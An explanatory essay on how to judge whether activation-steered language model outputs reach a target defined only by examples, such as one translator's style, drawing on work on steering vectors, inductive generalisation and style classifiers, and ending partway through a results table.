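# Judging whether steered outputs hit a target defined only by examples

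## Steering toward a target that is given only as examples

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without changing its weights or, usually, its prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and to produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations while the model writes. Researchers have used it to make models refuse requests, flatter their users, fill answers with emoji, or bring up a chosen topic whatever the question.

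Anyone who steers a model needs a way to tell whether the steering worked. If the target is "mentions bridges", a reader can check whether the output mentions them. Some targets, though, have no adequate description. For example, a publisher might want a model to translate in the style of a particular translator, but be able to define that style only with the translator's published pages. Both the steering and the judging then have to rely on those pages.

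### How a steering vector comes out of two piles of text

At a given layer and a given token the activation is a vector h, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The simplest recipe for a steering vector needs two piles of text. One is the exemplar set: texts that someone puts forward as instances of the target, each of them an exemplar. The other is the contrast set, which stands for "not the target" and often consists of whatever the model writes by default. The experimenter runs the model over both piles, records the activations at one layer, averages each pile and subtracts:

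v = (mean activation on the exemplars) − (mean activation on the contrast set)

While the model generates, each activation h at that layer then becomes

h + αv

where α, the steering strength, is a number that the experimenter picks. Suppose activations had only two numbers in them, the exemplars averaged (4, 1) and the contrast texts averaged (1, 2). Then v = (3, −1). A model sitting at (1, 2) lands exactly on the exemplars' average when α = 1, and at α = 2 it goes to (7, 0), well past it.

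Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that this plain subtraction is the best choice in one precise sense. Pair each exemplar with a contrast text and let D be the difference between their activations. If one fixed vector v has to carry every contrast text to its partner, the average squared error splits in two:

E‖D − v‖² = E‖D − mean(D)‖² + ‖mean(D) − v‖²

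Setting v to the mean of D makes the last term zero, and no other vector does better. The other term measures how much the direction toward the target varies across pairs, and it does not depend on v. The proof covers activations, not the text the model generates. Im and Li caution that the best vector depends on the data used to produce it, and that being best on average guarantees nothing for an individual text.

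That leftover term matters for style. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, argue that an author's style combines word choice, sentence rhythm, organisation and perspective, and that these parts can cancel when they are all represented by one direction. They computed separate directions for aspects such as tone and structure, then merged them with a rule that preserves the parts that conflict. On two of three benchmarks, this beat both single-direction steering methods on every style measure with both models tested. On the third, it did so with one of the two models.

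### Named targets and example-defined targets

A named target is one that a phrase identifies. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, starts from lists of such phrases, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". To get exemplars, it has a language model answer ordinary instructions while working the concept in. To score steered text, it inserts the phrase into a prompt that asks a language-model judge how well the text incorporates the concept, with separate ratings for relevance and fluency. Because the phrase is used both to generate exemplars and to score outputs, any lost exemplars could be replaced by generating more from the phrase.

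A target defined only by examples doesn't come with a phrase that describes it. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used novels that two professionals had each translated into English, and steered models toward one translator or the other. In a passage from *Pinocchio*, the first translator has "The salt water must have done it. The sea plays funny tricks." The second has "It must have been the effect of sea-water. The sea makes extraordinary changes." Both convey the Italian, and the difference between them is easy to see, but it is hard to write a judge's prompt that would select the first and not the second, since a word like "colloquial" only partly describes the difference.

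Scalena and colleagues tried to put a translator's style into words by showing GPT-4o twenty of the translator's passages beside the model's own default translations and asking for style guidelines. For the novel *Beware of Pity*, the guidelines called for "a balance between academic rigor and narrative engagement", an odd goal for a novel. When GPT-4o instead compared the book's two translators with each other, it recommended a tone that was "warm, welcoming, and direct". Models that followed written guidelines shifted toward the translator's style but, as measured by trained classifiers, ended up less like the translator than models shown the twenty passages. The difference was narrow for the smallest of the three models.

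Others report similar losses. In *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer*, Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch (2022) had a language model sum up the writing of ordinary Reddit users in a few adjectives. For one user it produced "clear, concise, persuasive, intelligent", which would fit a great many people. Tran and colleagues found that methods that rely on a written description matched the target author less well than steering did.

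Some of a style can evidently still be put into words. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, agree that free-form descriptions miss nuances and carry the describing model's biases. To get better descriptions, they generated 1.8 million texts from known style instructions, drawn from a list of 1,010 features, and trained a decoder to recover the instruction from a numerical representation of a text's style. On human-written texts, the decoded instructions brought new writing 26.1% closer to the target style than prompting a model with the target text did, as measured by the distance between style representations. This figure is a relative gain, however. The decoder also learned from instructions that combined at most ten features from the fixed list, so it is unlikely to describe a habit that the list lacks.

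Targets therefore range from named to example-defined. One of the Reddit authors Patel and colleagues imitated writes in capitals and leaves off the full stop, and one sentence can describe most of that style. A translator's sense of when to say the sea "plays funny tricks" is closer to the example-defined end.

### From exemplars to verdict

The *Pinocchio* case shows the whole process, and error can enter at every step. Twenty paragraphs by the first translator form the exemplar set, and the model's default translations of the same paragraphs form the contrast set. Subtracting the contrast set from the exemplar set gives v, and the model translates new paragraphs with αv added. A scorer, which may be a classifier, a similarity model, a language-model judge or a person, then decides whose manner each output has. The result is the percentage of paragraphs judged to be in the first translator's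 manner.

The exemplars can introduce an unintended trait, since twenty paragraphs might happen to be mostly dialogue. The contrast set can too, because subtraction removes only what the two sets share. Both sets here translate the same Italian text, so story content such as the puppet and the sea cancels out. The remaining difference includes everything that separates this translator from a machine, and much of that may be what any competent human translator would do. Using the second translator's paragraphs as the contrast set should, in principle, isolate something closer to the first translator's own habits. Scalena and colleagues tried both choices, with written guidelines and with their own more elaborate steering method, and found no clear winner.

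The choice of which activations to record is a less obvious weak point. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering operation fixed and varied only which text the model processed and which token's activations they recorded. Averaged over three models, the success rate was 0.476 when they used the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and 0.198 when they averaged activations over the tokens of a finished answer that displayed it. They argue that the useful state is the one just before the model produces the behaviour, and that the traces left afterwards are less useful for steering.

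This is awkward for targets defined only by examples, because the obvious approach is to average over the finished examples, and nobody can write a prompt that asks for the behaviour. Ye and colleagues also tested prompts that show several complete demonstrations and stop just before the next one. These prompts need no description of the behaviour, but the best results came from adding an explicit instruction to them, which an example-defined target doesn't have.

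The steering strength α must be large enough to change the text but not so large that it ruins it. When Scalena and colleagues set α very high with their own steering method, the output was mostly nonsense, but their classifier still labeled it as a human translator's work. Both the steering and the classifier failed, yet the result was scored as a success.

The last example points to a general problem with the chain. It ends in a single score, from which we cannot tell which step was responsible. A low score might mean that the vector is bad, that α is badly chosen, or that the imitation is good but the scorer cannot recognise it.

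### Changed, moved closer, arrived

A verdict can also mislead people if they confuse whether the output changed, whether it moved toward the target, and whether it reached the target. A steered translation of *Pinocchio* could read quite unlike the default translation, and more like human writing, but still resemble the first translator's work no more than the second's.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, describe the distinction geometrically. They studied rewriting by prompting, without intervening on activations, but the same description applies to activation steering. Each text is a point whose coordinates are measured attributes such as reading difficulty and formality. Call the starting text z₀, the goal z* and the output ẑ. The remaining error is the distance from ẑ to z*. Its component along the line from z₀ to z* measures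 over- or undershooting, and its component perpendicular to that line measures unrequested changes.

Suppose the output starts at (0, 0), the goal is at (1, 0), and steering moves the output to (0.6, 0.8). The output has moved a distance of 1, the same as the original distance to the goal, and has covered 60% of the way in the right direction. But it is still about 0.89 from the goal, because most of its movement was sideways. Sideways movement was common in practice. In the best of the models Chang and colleagues compared, the median share of movement at right angles to the request was 0.718.

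Their method needs coordinates that everyone accepts, and a translator's style has none. Patel and colleagues instead used a model trained to place texts by the same author near each other, which provides a space without requiring named axes. They rewrote one Reddit user's posts in another's style and computed two scores. "Away" is the distance between the rewritten posts and the original author, as a share of the distance between the two authors, capped at 1. "Towards" is the share of the gap to the target author that the rewriting closed.

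Paraphrasing the posts in neutral language, with no attempt at imitation, scored 0.78 to 0.91 on Away, depending on the set of authors, and 0.01 to 0.05 on Towards. Measuring only change would have made this look like a strong result.

Steered outputs can also move toward the target without reaching it. Patel and colleagues had an authorship model rank 111,396 candidate authors for each set of rewritten posts. Among authors who wrote on varied subjects, posts rewritten with their imitation method got the target author ranked above the original author in up to 60% of cases, but into the top eight in at most 1%. The target authors' genuine posts got them into the top eight in 67% of cases, so the 1% should be compared with 67% rather than 100%. Reaching a target defined by examples can only mean scoring about as well as held-out exemplars, which are exemplars not used in any step of building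 or tuning the steering.

### Why antonyms are easy to score and a voice is not

A target given only as examples is not necessarily hard to judge. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) steered models toward tasks given only as input-output pairs, such as a word followed by its opposite. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the general idea as distilling the function behind a few demonstrations into a single vector.

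In the simplest version, Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's activation at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the result at one layer while the model processed a new word without any examples. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. A better vector, built from ten of the model's attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens), raised accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. They counted only words that the model could already handle when given ten examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out.

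The experimenter can score an output by checking whether its text matches the correct answer. The example pairs imply a rule that determines the answer for each new word, so the experimenter knows the answer before the model produces any output.

No such list exists for the first translator's manner. The published translation of a held-out paragraph is only one version the translator might have written, so an output that shares hardly a phrase with it could still be a fine imitation. A close match can even be a bad sign. Tran and colleagues found that directly prompting a model to imitate an exemplar earned high style scores because the model copied the exemplar's wording, so they greyed those scores out of their results. Style is also hard to separate from subject matter. Patel and colleagues point out that there may be no convincing way to put a video-game fan's post into the style of a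 distinguished politician, in which case no right answer exists. An experimenter can't simply ask people either, because the untrained readers in Patel and colleagues' study agreed only modestly about which of two authors a rewritten post sounded like.

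## How much a finite set of examples fixes the target

Any finite set of examples fits more than one target, so even careful readers can disagree about whether an output hits the target. For example, two people might read the same twenty paragraphs by a translator, and one might notice the short sentences while the other notices the old-fashioned idioms. Both are right about the paragraphs, but the first will probably see an output with short sentences and modern idioms as a good imitation, and the second will probably see it as a poor one.

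### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some time t and found them all green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is both green and grue, so these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But an emerald first examined after t will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. Anyone can define endlessly many words like "grue", and each yields another prediction that the observations support equally well.

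Goodman rejected the natural objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. He used a companion word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time. Each vocabulary can be defined from the other in the same way, so logic and grammar give no reason to prefer ours.

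When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman's own solution is to choose the one whose predicates are better entrenched. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it, or words that cover the same things, in far more past predictions. This rule describes how people choose predicates but does not justify the choice. Howard Kahane argues in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that entrenchment fails to solve the riddle.

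Someone judging steered text only has to work out which target the person who supplied the examples has in mind, without having to justify choosing it over others that fit. Pages from the opening chapters all fit the reading "write like the first translator up to chapter 20 and like the second translator after that", but nobody who supplies those pages means that, and entrenchment rules it out.

Entrenchment helps much less when the rival descriptions are all ordinary. "Colloquial", "old-fashioned" and "written by a human" all have long records of use, and a translator's paragraphs may fit all three. When two conflicting hypotheses both have support and neither uses better entrenched words, Goodman called them nonprojectible, meaning that the evidence so far does not justify extending either to new cases.

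### Learning a concept from 16, 8, 2 and 64

People learn concepts from a handful of examples, though, so something must narrow the options. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with a number game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and a player who has seen a few accepted numbers rates how likely the program is to accept others.

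Eight people saw example numbers and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to the same set. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9 and 17 a little higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. "Even numbers" and "all numbers under 80" fit those four examples just as well, but almost nobody generalised that way. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, their ratings fell gradually and dropped below one half about two or three numbers outside the examples' range.

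Tenenbaum's explanation treats a hypothesis h as a set of numbers, and |h| is how many numbers are in it. Suppose the examples are random draws from the true concept. Then the probability of seeing a particular run of n examples is

p(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if every example is in h, and 0 otherwise

When examples are drawn at random from a set, they are more probable under a smaller set that contains them all than under a larger one. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. If the concept were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence for four random draws all to be powers of two.

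"Powers of two from 2 to 64" has 6 members and "even numbers" has 50. After the single example 16, the likelihoods are 1/6 and 1/50, a ratio of about 8 to 1 in favour of the powers of two. After all four examples, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1.

Used alone, the size principle favors hypotheses that are too narrow. "All powers of two except 4 and 32" contains only 2, 8, 16 and 64, so its likelihood is (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times that of all six powers of two. The hypothesis with the highest likelihood is always the one that contains only the examples themselves. In the translator's case, that hypothesis would be that the style consists of exactly these twenty paragraphs, so only a copy would match it.

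To avoid this, the learner also needs a prior, p(h), which is how plausible each hypothesis is before the learner sees any examples. The updated probability of a hypothesis is proportional to p(examples | h) × p(h). Tenenbaum's model included 5,083 hypotheses, namely familiar mathematical properties and unbroken ranges of numbers, and gave no weight to gerrymandered sets. The prior thus plays much the same role as Goodman's entrenchment. To rate a new number, the model averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their updated probabilities.

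This model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version that ignored the size of hypotheses and 47% for a version that always chose the smallest hypothesis consistent with the examples.

Examples of a literary style are probably more like 16, 23, 19 and 20 than like powers of two. The range 16–23 has 8 members and the range 15–24 has 10, so those four numbers favour the narrower range by only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. Tenenbaum found that generalisation sharpens slowly when many hypotheses of similar size overlap. In a related task, where the concepts were rectangles in a space of continuous features, sharpening took about 50 examples. Sentence length and formality also vary continuously, and "this translator" overlaps heavily with "translators who trained at about the same time". This loose analogy suggests that twenty paragraphs may rule out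 distant interpretations of a style but leave many close ones.

### When someone picked the examples by hand

The 4,800 to 1 depends on random sampling, and exemplar sets are rarely random samples. People usually pick them.

*Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, by Navarro, Dry and Lee, describes someone trying to learn how strong beer is. The first two beers are both Victoria Bitter, at 4.6% alcohol, followed by a Tooheys New at 4.6% and a Coopers Pale Ale at 4.5%. If these were four random draws from all beers, they would be strong evidence that beer has between 4% and 5% alcohol. But the second Victoria Bitter adds no information, and all three brands are Australian and often served in the same places. The four observations might be worth one or two independent ones, and a drinker who knew this would not be astonished to find that Duvel, a Belgian beer, has 8.5% alcohol.

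Navarro and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let θ be the probability that an example is a genuine random draw from the concept. Otherwise the example is merely consistent with the concept and gives no reason to prefer a small hypothesis. With 100 possible numbers, the likelihood of one example that belongs to h becomes

(1 − θ)/100 + θ/|h|

Applied to the number game, this changes the odds for "powers of two from 2 to 64" against "even numbers" as follows.

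| θ | After one example | After four examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all random draws) | 8.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 to 1 | 1,200 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 0 (no random draws) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

In two experiments with simpler, one-dimensional concepts, most people generalised as though θ were between 0 and 1, and the value varied widely from person to person. Two judges who see the same examples can therefore draw the target's boundary in different places without either being wrong. Fernbach (2006) found in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* that people followed the size principle more often, though still not consistently, when told explicitly that the examples came from the concept.

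The formula accounts for examples that carry too little information, but not for examples that can mislead because someone selected them for a reason. If a publisher picks the translator's twenty most vivid paragraphs, their shared vividness reflects the publisher's choice. In a random sample, it would be good evidence that vividness is essential to the target. A scorer built on the publisher's selection could mark down a faithful imitation of the translator's plainer pages.

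Deliberate selection can also help, if the learner knows about it. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught others a text pattern by giving strings that did or did not match it. The helpful examples were clustered and far from independent, yet they could make learning much easier. In five experiments, Lewis and Frank replicated an earlier finding that learners generalise more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher supplies the example, though the effect was smaller than originally reported. An evaluator who receives hand-picked exemplars should therefore ask how the supplier picked them, because "the most typical pages" and "the pages I like best" support different inferences.

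### What the contrast set decides

The contrast set narrows the target too, because it settles which of the exemplars' many properties count.

Suppose once more that activations consist of only two numbers. The first tracks whether a human or a machine wrote the translation, and the second tracks which of two translators it resembles. The model's default translations average (0, 0), the first translator's paragraphs average (4, 1), and the second translator's average (4, −1). Subtracting the machine average from the first translator's gives the direction (4, 1), which is mostly human-likeness. Subtracting the second translator's average instead gives (0, 2), which contains no human-likeness because both translators are human.

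Either direction can serve as a crude scorer: multiply the text's two numbers by the direction's two numbers and add the products.

| Text | Score with (4, 1), fitted against the machine | Score with (0, 2), fitted against the other translator |
|---|---|---|
| First translator (4, 1) | 17 | 2 |
| Second translator (4, −1) | 15 | −2 |
| Default machine translation (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Machine translation with some of the first translator's habits (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

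The scorer fitted against machine translation gives the wrong translator 88% of the right translator's score. The scorer fitted against the other translator separates the two humans cleanly, but it doesn't separate the first translator from a machine text with a few of the same habits. An evaluator whose target is "this translator" needs both contrasts, one to rule out machine text and one to rule out the other translator. This may partly explain why Scalena and colleagues found neither contrast set clearly better for steering.

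In their main experiments, Scalena and colleagues contrasted each target translator with machine translation. Their trained classifiers gave two figures for each steered output: the probability that it read like either human translator, and the probability that it read like the intended one. For Llama 3.1 8B, their own steering method averaged 0.59 on human-likeness and 0.31 on the intended translator. These averages cover both translators as targets in turn, so a method that made the output more human without favouring either would score about half of 0.59 on the intended translator, or 0.30. The steering had evidently reached "human-like". There is hardly any sign in these figures that it had reached the particular translator. (The halving is only a rough guide, since the unsteered outputs scored 0.24 and 0.08, where the same argument predicts 0.12.)

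The choice of reading changes which method looks best. With the same model, plain subtraction scored 0.55 on human-likeness and 0.36 on the intended translator. ReFT, which learns its change to the activations from the twenty examples, scored 0.53 and 0.38. Scalena and colleagues' method came first of the three on human-likeness and last on the intended translator. On Gemma 2 9B it did better on the narrower measure, with 0.46 and 0.33.

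### Models resolve the ambiguity in their own way

When the data fit several interpretations, a model still learns one of them, and which one depends on the model's own tendencies. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described this general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained models for tasks such as image recognition and medical prediction several times, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. The models did about equally well on held-out data of the same kind but behaved differently when conditions changed, so good held-out scores did not show that two models had learned the same thing.

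In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave GPT-3 models ambiguous labelled examples, in which two features predicted the label equally well. They then tested the models on texts where the two features predicted different labels. The models strongly preferred some features over others, and tended, for example, to go by a text's sentiment rather than its punctuation. A written instruction or a more meaningful label could shift the preference, but strong preferences were hard to overcome. This matters for style because a translator's habits may include the kind of surface detail these models passed over, such as frequent semicolons. GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer models may have different preferences.

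More recently, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, had language models play the number game. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of examples, asked whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged to the same concept, and compared its answers with existing data from people. When o1-mini saw only one number, it mostly stuck to that number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a rule with it. With four examples this difference largely disappeared, and o1-mini came about as close as people did to the predictions of a Bayesian model like Tenenbaum's.

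To find out why, Bazigaran and Sohn removed parts of the Bayesian model and checked which version best matched each player, scoring the mismatch from 0 (identical answers) to 1. The version that drops the prior and picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood was the worst match for people, at 0.66, and the best match for o1-mini, at 0.42. Taken to its limit, this rule treats the listed examples as the whole concept. A model with this tendency that sees one example of a style may accept little besides near copies of it.

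This evidence has limits. Bazigaran and Sohn's prompts asked for a direct yes or no with minimal instructions, which may have encouraged narrow answers. Three other models they tried, including GPT-4o, gave less systematic answers than o1-mini. All four models are now old, and Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests on newer ones. Numbers are also much simpler than prose. Still, anyone who uses a language model to build or score an example-defined target should expect it to fill the gaps in the examples differently from a person.

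### Narrowing the target

An evaluator can't remove the ambiguity entirely but can reduce it a good deal before scoring anything.

The easiest way to narrow down the target is to collect varied examples. If a trait such as dialogue appears in half of a translator's paragraphs, the chance that twenty random paragraphs all contain it is about one in a million. For a trait that appears in nine paragraphs out of ten, the chance is 12%, so twenty examples can make a common habit look universal. These figures assume independent draws. Twenty consecutive paragraphs from one long conversation may be worth no more than a few independent ones.

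Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't make up for a lack of variety. Scalena and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B toward the translators of *Crime and Punishment* and found that their method kept improving as they added examples. More examples give a better estimate of what the examples have in common. But the study's data contained only one novel per source language, so adding paragraphs could not show whether the target was a translator's general style or their style in that one book. Pages from another book by the same translator would help separate the two and make it harder to mistake the book's topic for the translator's style.

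Near-miss negatives, which are texts that resemble the target but fall outside it, can rule out candidate targets that positive examples can't. In the number game, telling the player that 10 is not in the concept rules out "even numbers", whereas ruling out 87 doesn't help the player choose between "even numbers" and "powers of two", because neither includes it. For the first translator, the second translator's version of the same paragraph is a near miss, and a weather report is a remote negative. People use negative examples in more complicated ways than this. In *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015) note that a negative example usually makes people less willing to generalise, and they examine how exceptions depend on what people assume about where the examples came from. A human judge should therefore know why the negatives were included.

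The evaluator can list other targets that the same examples would fit, and a language model can help draft the list. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) models concept learning in a similar way. It uses a language model to find candidate concepts, expressed in ordinary language, and weighs them with a prior. If the target is one translator's style, a written description won't fully capture it, but that matters less here because the list only has to name the wrong targets. Those, such as "any human translator" or "lively dialogue", are easy to describe.

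Each rival suggests a test text on which it disagrees with the intended target.

| Test text | "Any human translator" | "Lively dialogue" | "The first translator" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation, by the second translator | fits | fits | does not fit |
| A description of the sea, by the first translator | fits | does not fit | fits |
| A conversation, by the unsteered model | does not fit | fits | does not fit |

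A scorer that accepts both human texts and rejects the machine's is probably measuring human-likeness, while one that accepts both conversations is probably measuring dialogue. A similar comparison can test the steering. If the steered model sounds like the first translator in conversations but not in descriptions, the vector may encode little besides dialogue.

Some disagreements can't be settled from the texts because they concern what the supplier of the examples wants. A publisher may or may not want a translator's dated spelling or habit of cutting difficult sentences. The evaluator should ask the supplier questions whose answers would rule out some of the remaining readings. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the evaluator can ask whether 10 and 32 belong. A "no" to 10 eliminates "even numbers", and a "yes" to 32 eliminates "all powers of two except 4 and 32". Unlike the 4,800 to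 1 ratio, these conclusions don't depend on how anyone picked the original four numbers.

The people who supply the examples can also be unsure what the target includes. If the publisher can't say whether dated spelling is part of the target, the target is undecided on that point, and the evaluator can score the outputs both ways and report both results.

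## Classifiers trained on the examples

Once a publisher has said which reading of the examples counts, the most direct way to score the outputs is with a classifier, a model trained on the exemplars and some texts of other kinds to sort new texts into a few classes. It learns a translator's style from pages the translator wrote, so nobody has to describe that style. Scalena and colleagues judged the style of all their steered translations this way. Their classifiers classified nonsense as human, for a reason that applies to most classifiers built from exemplars.

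### Building the classifier

An evaluator first divides up the exemplars, using some to build the steering, more to train the classifier, a few (the validation set) to decide when to stop training, and the rest as a held-out test set. Scalena and colleagues took their double translations from a dataset called PAR3, using one book for each of seven languages. They used 745 paragraphs of *Pinocchio* for training, 82 for validation and 107 for testing. They reserved another 20 from each book for steering and prompting.

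The evaluator then has to choose the other classes. Scalena and colleagues used three classes: the first translator, the second translator, and the default output of the model they meant to steer. Every paragraph supplied one text to each class, so story content doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, just as it cancelled out of the steering vector. The classifier receives only the English text, so it can't compare the translation with the original.

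They added a final layer with one output per class to XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. They trained it for six passes over the training texts and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. They trained a separate classifier for each combination of the three models and seven books, 21 in all, because Llama and Gemma translate differently.

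Before using a classifier on steered text, the evaluator checks it on held-out text whose class is known. Scalena and colleagues' classifiers averaged 86% accuracy, with language averages ranging from 77% (Japanese) to 99% (Chinese). Random guessing among three classes would give 33%.

| Book (source language) | Training paragraphs per class | Test paragraphs | Accuracy of the three classifiers |
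|---|---|---|---|
| *Pinocchio* (Italian) | 745 | 107 | 0.78–0.85 |
| *Around the World in Eighty Days* (French) | 829 | 120 | 0.87–0.90 |
| *The Diary of a Young Girl* (Dutch) | 769 | 110 | 0.78–0.82 |
| *Beware of Pity* (German) | 606 | 96 | 0.84–0.90 |
| *Crime and Punishment* (Russian) | 1,517 | 224 | 0.90–0.92 |
| *No Longer Human* (Japanese) | 652 | 81 | 0.76–0.79 |
| *Dream of the Red Chamber* (Chinese) | 694 | 92 | 0.98–0.99 |

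The amount of training text explains little of the spread in accuracy. The Japanese and Chinese books have almost the same number of paragraphs, yet their accuracies differ by about 20 points. How much the translators differ probably matters more. In one line of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, the first translator writes that a Taoist "acquiesced" with the words "Such being the case", while the second simply has him say "Very good".

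### What the accuracy leaves open

Random guessing is too low a baseline for this kind of classifier. One that recognises machine output perfectly but guesses between the two translators scores (100 + 50 + 50)/3, or 67%. A classifier with 77% accuracy could recognise machine output perfectly and still identify the right translator only about 65% of the time. The reported accuracies are overall figures, so they don't show whether this is true of the Japanese classifiers. Before relying on a score for "this translator", the evaluator needs the confusion matrix, which shows how often texts from each true class were assigned to each class.

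High accuracy on human text also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on imitations. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes three novelists, Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, by the frequencies of short runs of characters. It scored 0.947 to 1.00 on held-out human text. On imitations by language models, it recognised the intended author in 56% of GPT's texts, 67% of Gemini's and 76% of Mistral's. For one of the three authors, it recognised 47% of Gemini's imitations and 84% of Mistral's. Mistral may have imitated the authors better, or the other models may have left traces of their own that disturb the character counts. Either could produce these scores.

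Much work in this area relies on the unproven assumption that a classifier accurate on real examples is also accurate on generated text. *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) trained a classifier on novelists' real sentences, then used it to grade sentences that other models generated in those novelists' styles. The classifier got 87% of held-out real sentences right, but this doesn't show how accurate it was on the generated ones.

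Most exemplar sets also lack parallel versions of the same text, so the classifier can go by topic. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*. They steered a model to write abstracts in the styles of 203 machine-learning researchers and scored the results with a classifier that turns each abstract into a list of numbers and picks the most common author among the three nearest stored abstracts. The classifier named the right author for 53.2% of real abstracts, compared with 0.5% for guessing. It also named the right author for 31.0% of abstracts that the unsteered model wrote from an outline of the author's paper, with no information about the author's style, so topic alone was enough for more than half of the score on real text.

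Popp and colleagues respond by comparing every score with both 31.0% and 53.2%. A model fine-tuned to follow three of an author's abstracts scored 49.8%, which is 94% of the 53.2% that real abstracts score, but only 85% of the way from 31.0% to 53.2%. When the fine-tuned model wrote about somebody else's paper in the target author's style, the score fell to 0.3%. They point out that this could mean either that the classifier can't recognise an author on an unfamiliar subject or that the model can't carry a style over to one.

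In *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) try to keep the classifier from relying on topic. They treat an author's texts as a mixture of what the author tends to write about and how they write it. To separate the two, they have a language model restate the texts in a neutral style, train a temporary add-on to the classifier's model on the restatements, and find the directions in activation space that the add-on depends on most. They then remove those directions while training the real classifier. On three benchmarks of literature, social media and news, this beat the strongest earlier method by up to 29%. The method removes only the content directions the add-on found, so some topic information may remain.

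### Steered translations under the classifier

For each steered translation, the classifier gives three probabilities that add up to 1. Scalena and colleagues turned these into three measures. The first two are the figures given earlier for human-likeness and the intended translator. Suppose the target is the first translator and the probabilities are 0.60 for machine, 0.30 for the first translator and 0.10 for the second.

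- H (human-likeness) is p(first translator) + p(second translator), here 0.40.
- P (personalisation) is p(target translator), here 0.30.
- P FLIP is the share of paragraphs whose most probable class was "machine" before the intervention and is the target translator after it. This paragraph doesn't count, because its most probable class is still "machine".

H and P are averages over paragraphs, so they reflect partial shifts in a paragraph's scores, whereas P FLIP counts only label changes. A paragraph that goes from 0.95 machine to 0.55 machine and 0.40 target doesn't flip, but one that goes from 0.41 machine and 0.39 target to 0.39 machine and 0.41 target does.

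Flips like the second can result from small changes in wording. Under two different sets of written guidelines, Gemma 2 9B produced nearly identical translations of a *Pinocchio* paragraph about a hungry yawn. The first had "alone", "his hunger" and "opened" where the other had "all alone", "sheer hunger" and "gaped open". The classifier labelled the first as machine translation and the other as the second translator's work, although none of the three changed phrases appears in what the second translator wrote.

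Scalena and colleagues compared six ways of producing a translation:

- Zero-shot prompting asks for a translation and nothing more.
- The written description adds GPT-4o's style guidelines.
- 20-shot prompting puts the 20 paragraphs themselves in the prompt.
- ActAdd is the plain subtraction, with α = 2.
- ReFT learns its adjustment from the 20 paragraphs.
- Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. They picked the 40 features that best told the translator's examples from machine ones. During generation they raise the translator's features to at least their usual value, lower the machine's to at most theirs, convert the result back into an activation and scale it by α = 5.

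Each cell in the table gives H, P and P FLIP, averaged over the seven languages and both translators as targets.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.21 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.15 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.24 / 0.08 / 0.05 |
| Written description | 0.30 / 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.41 / 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.56 / 0.23 / 0.21 |
| 20-shot | 0.37 / 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.48 / 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.32 / 0.28 |
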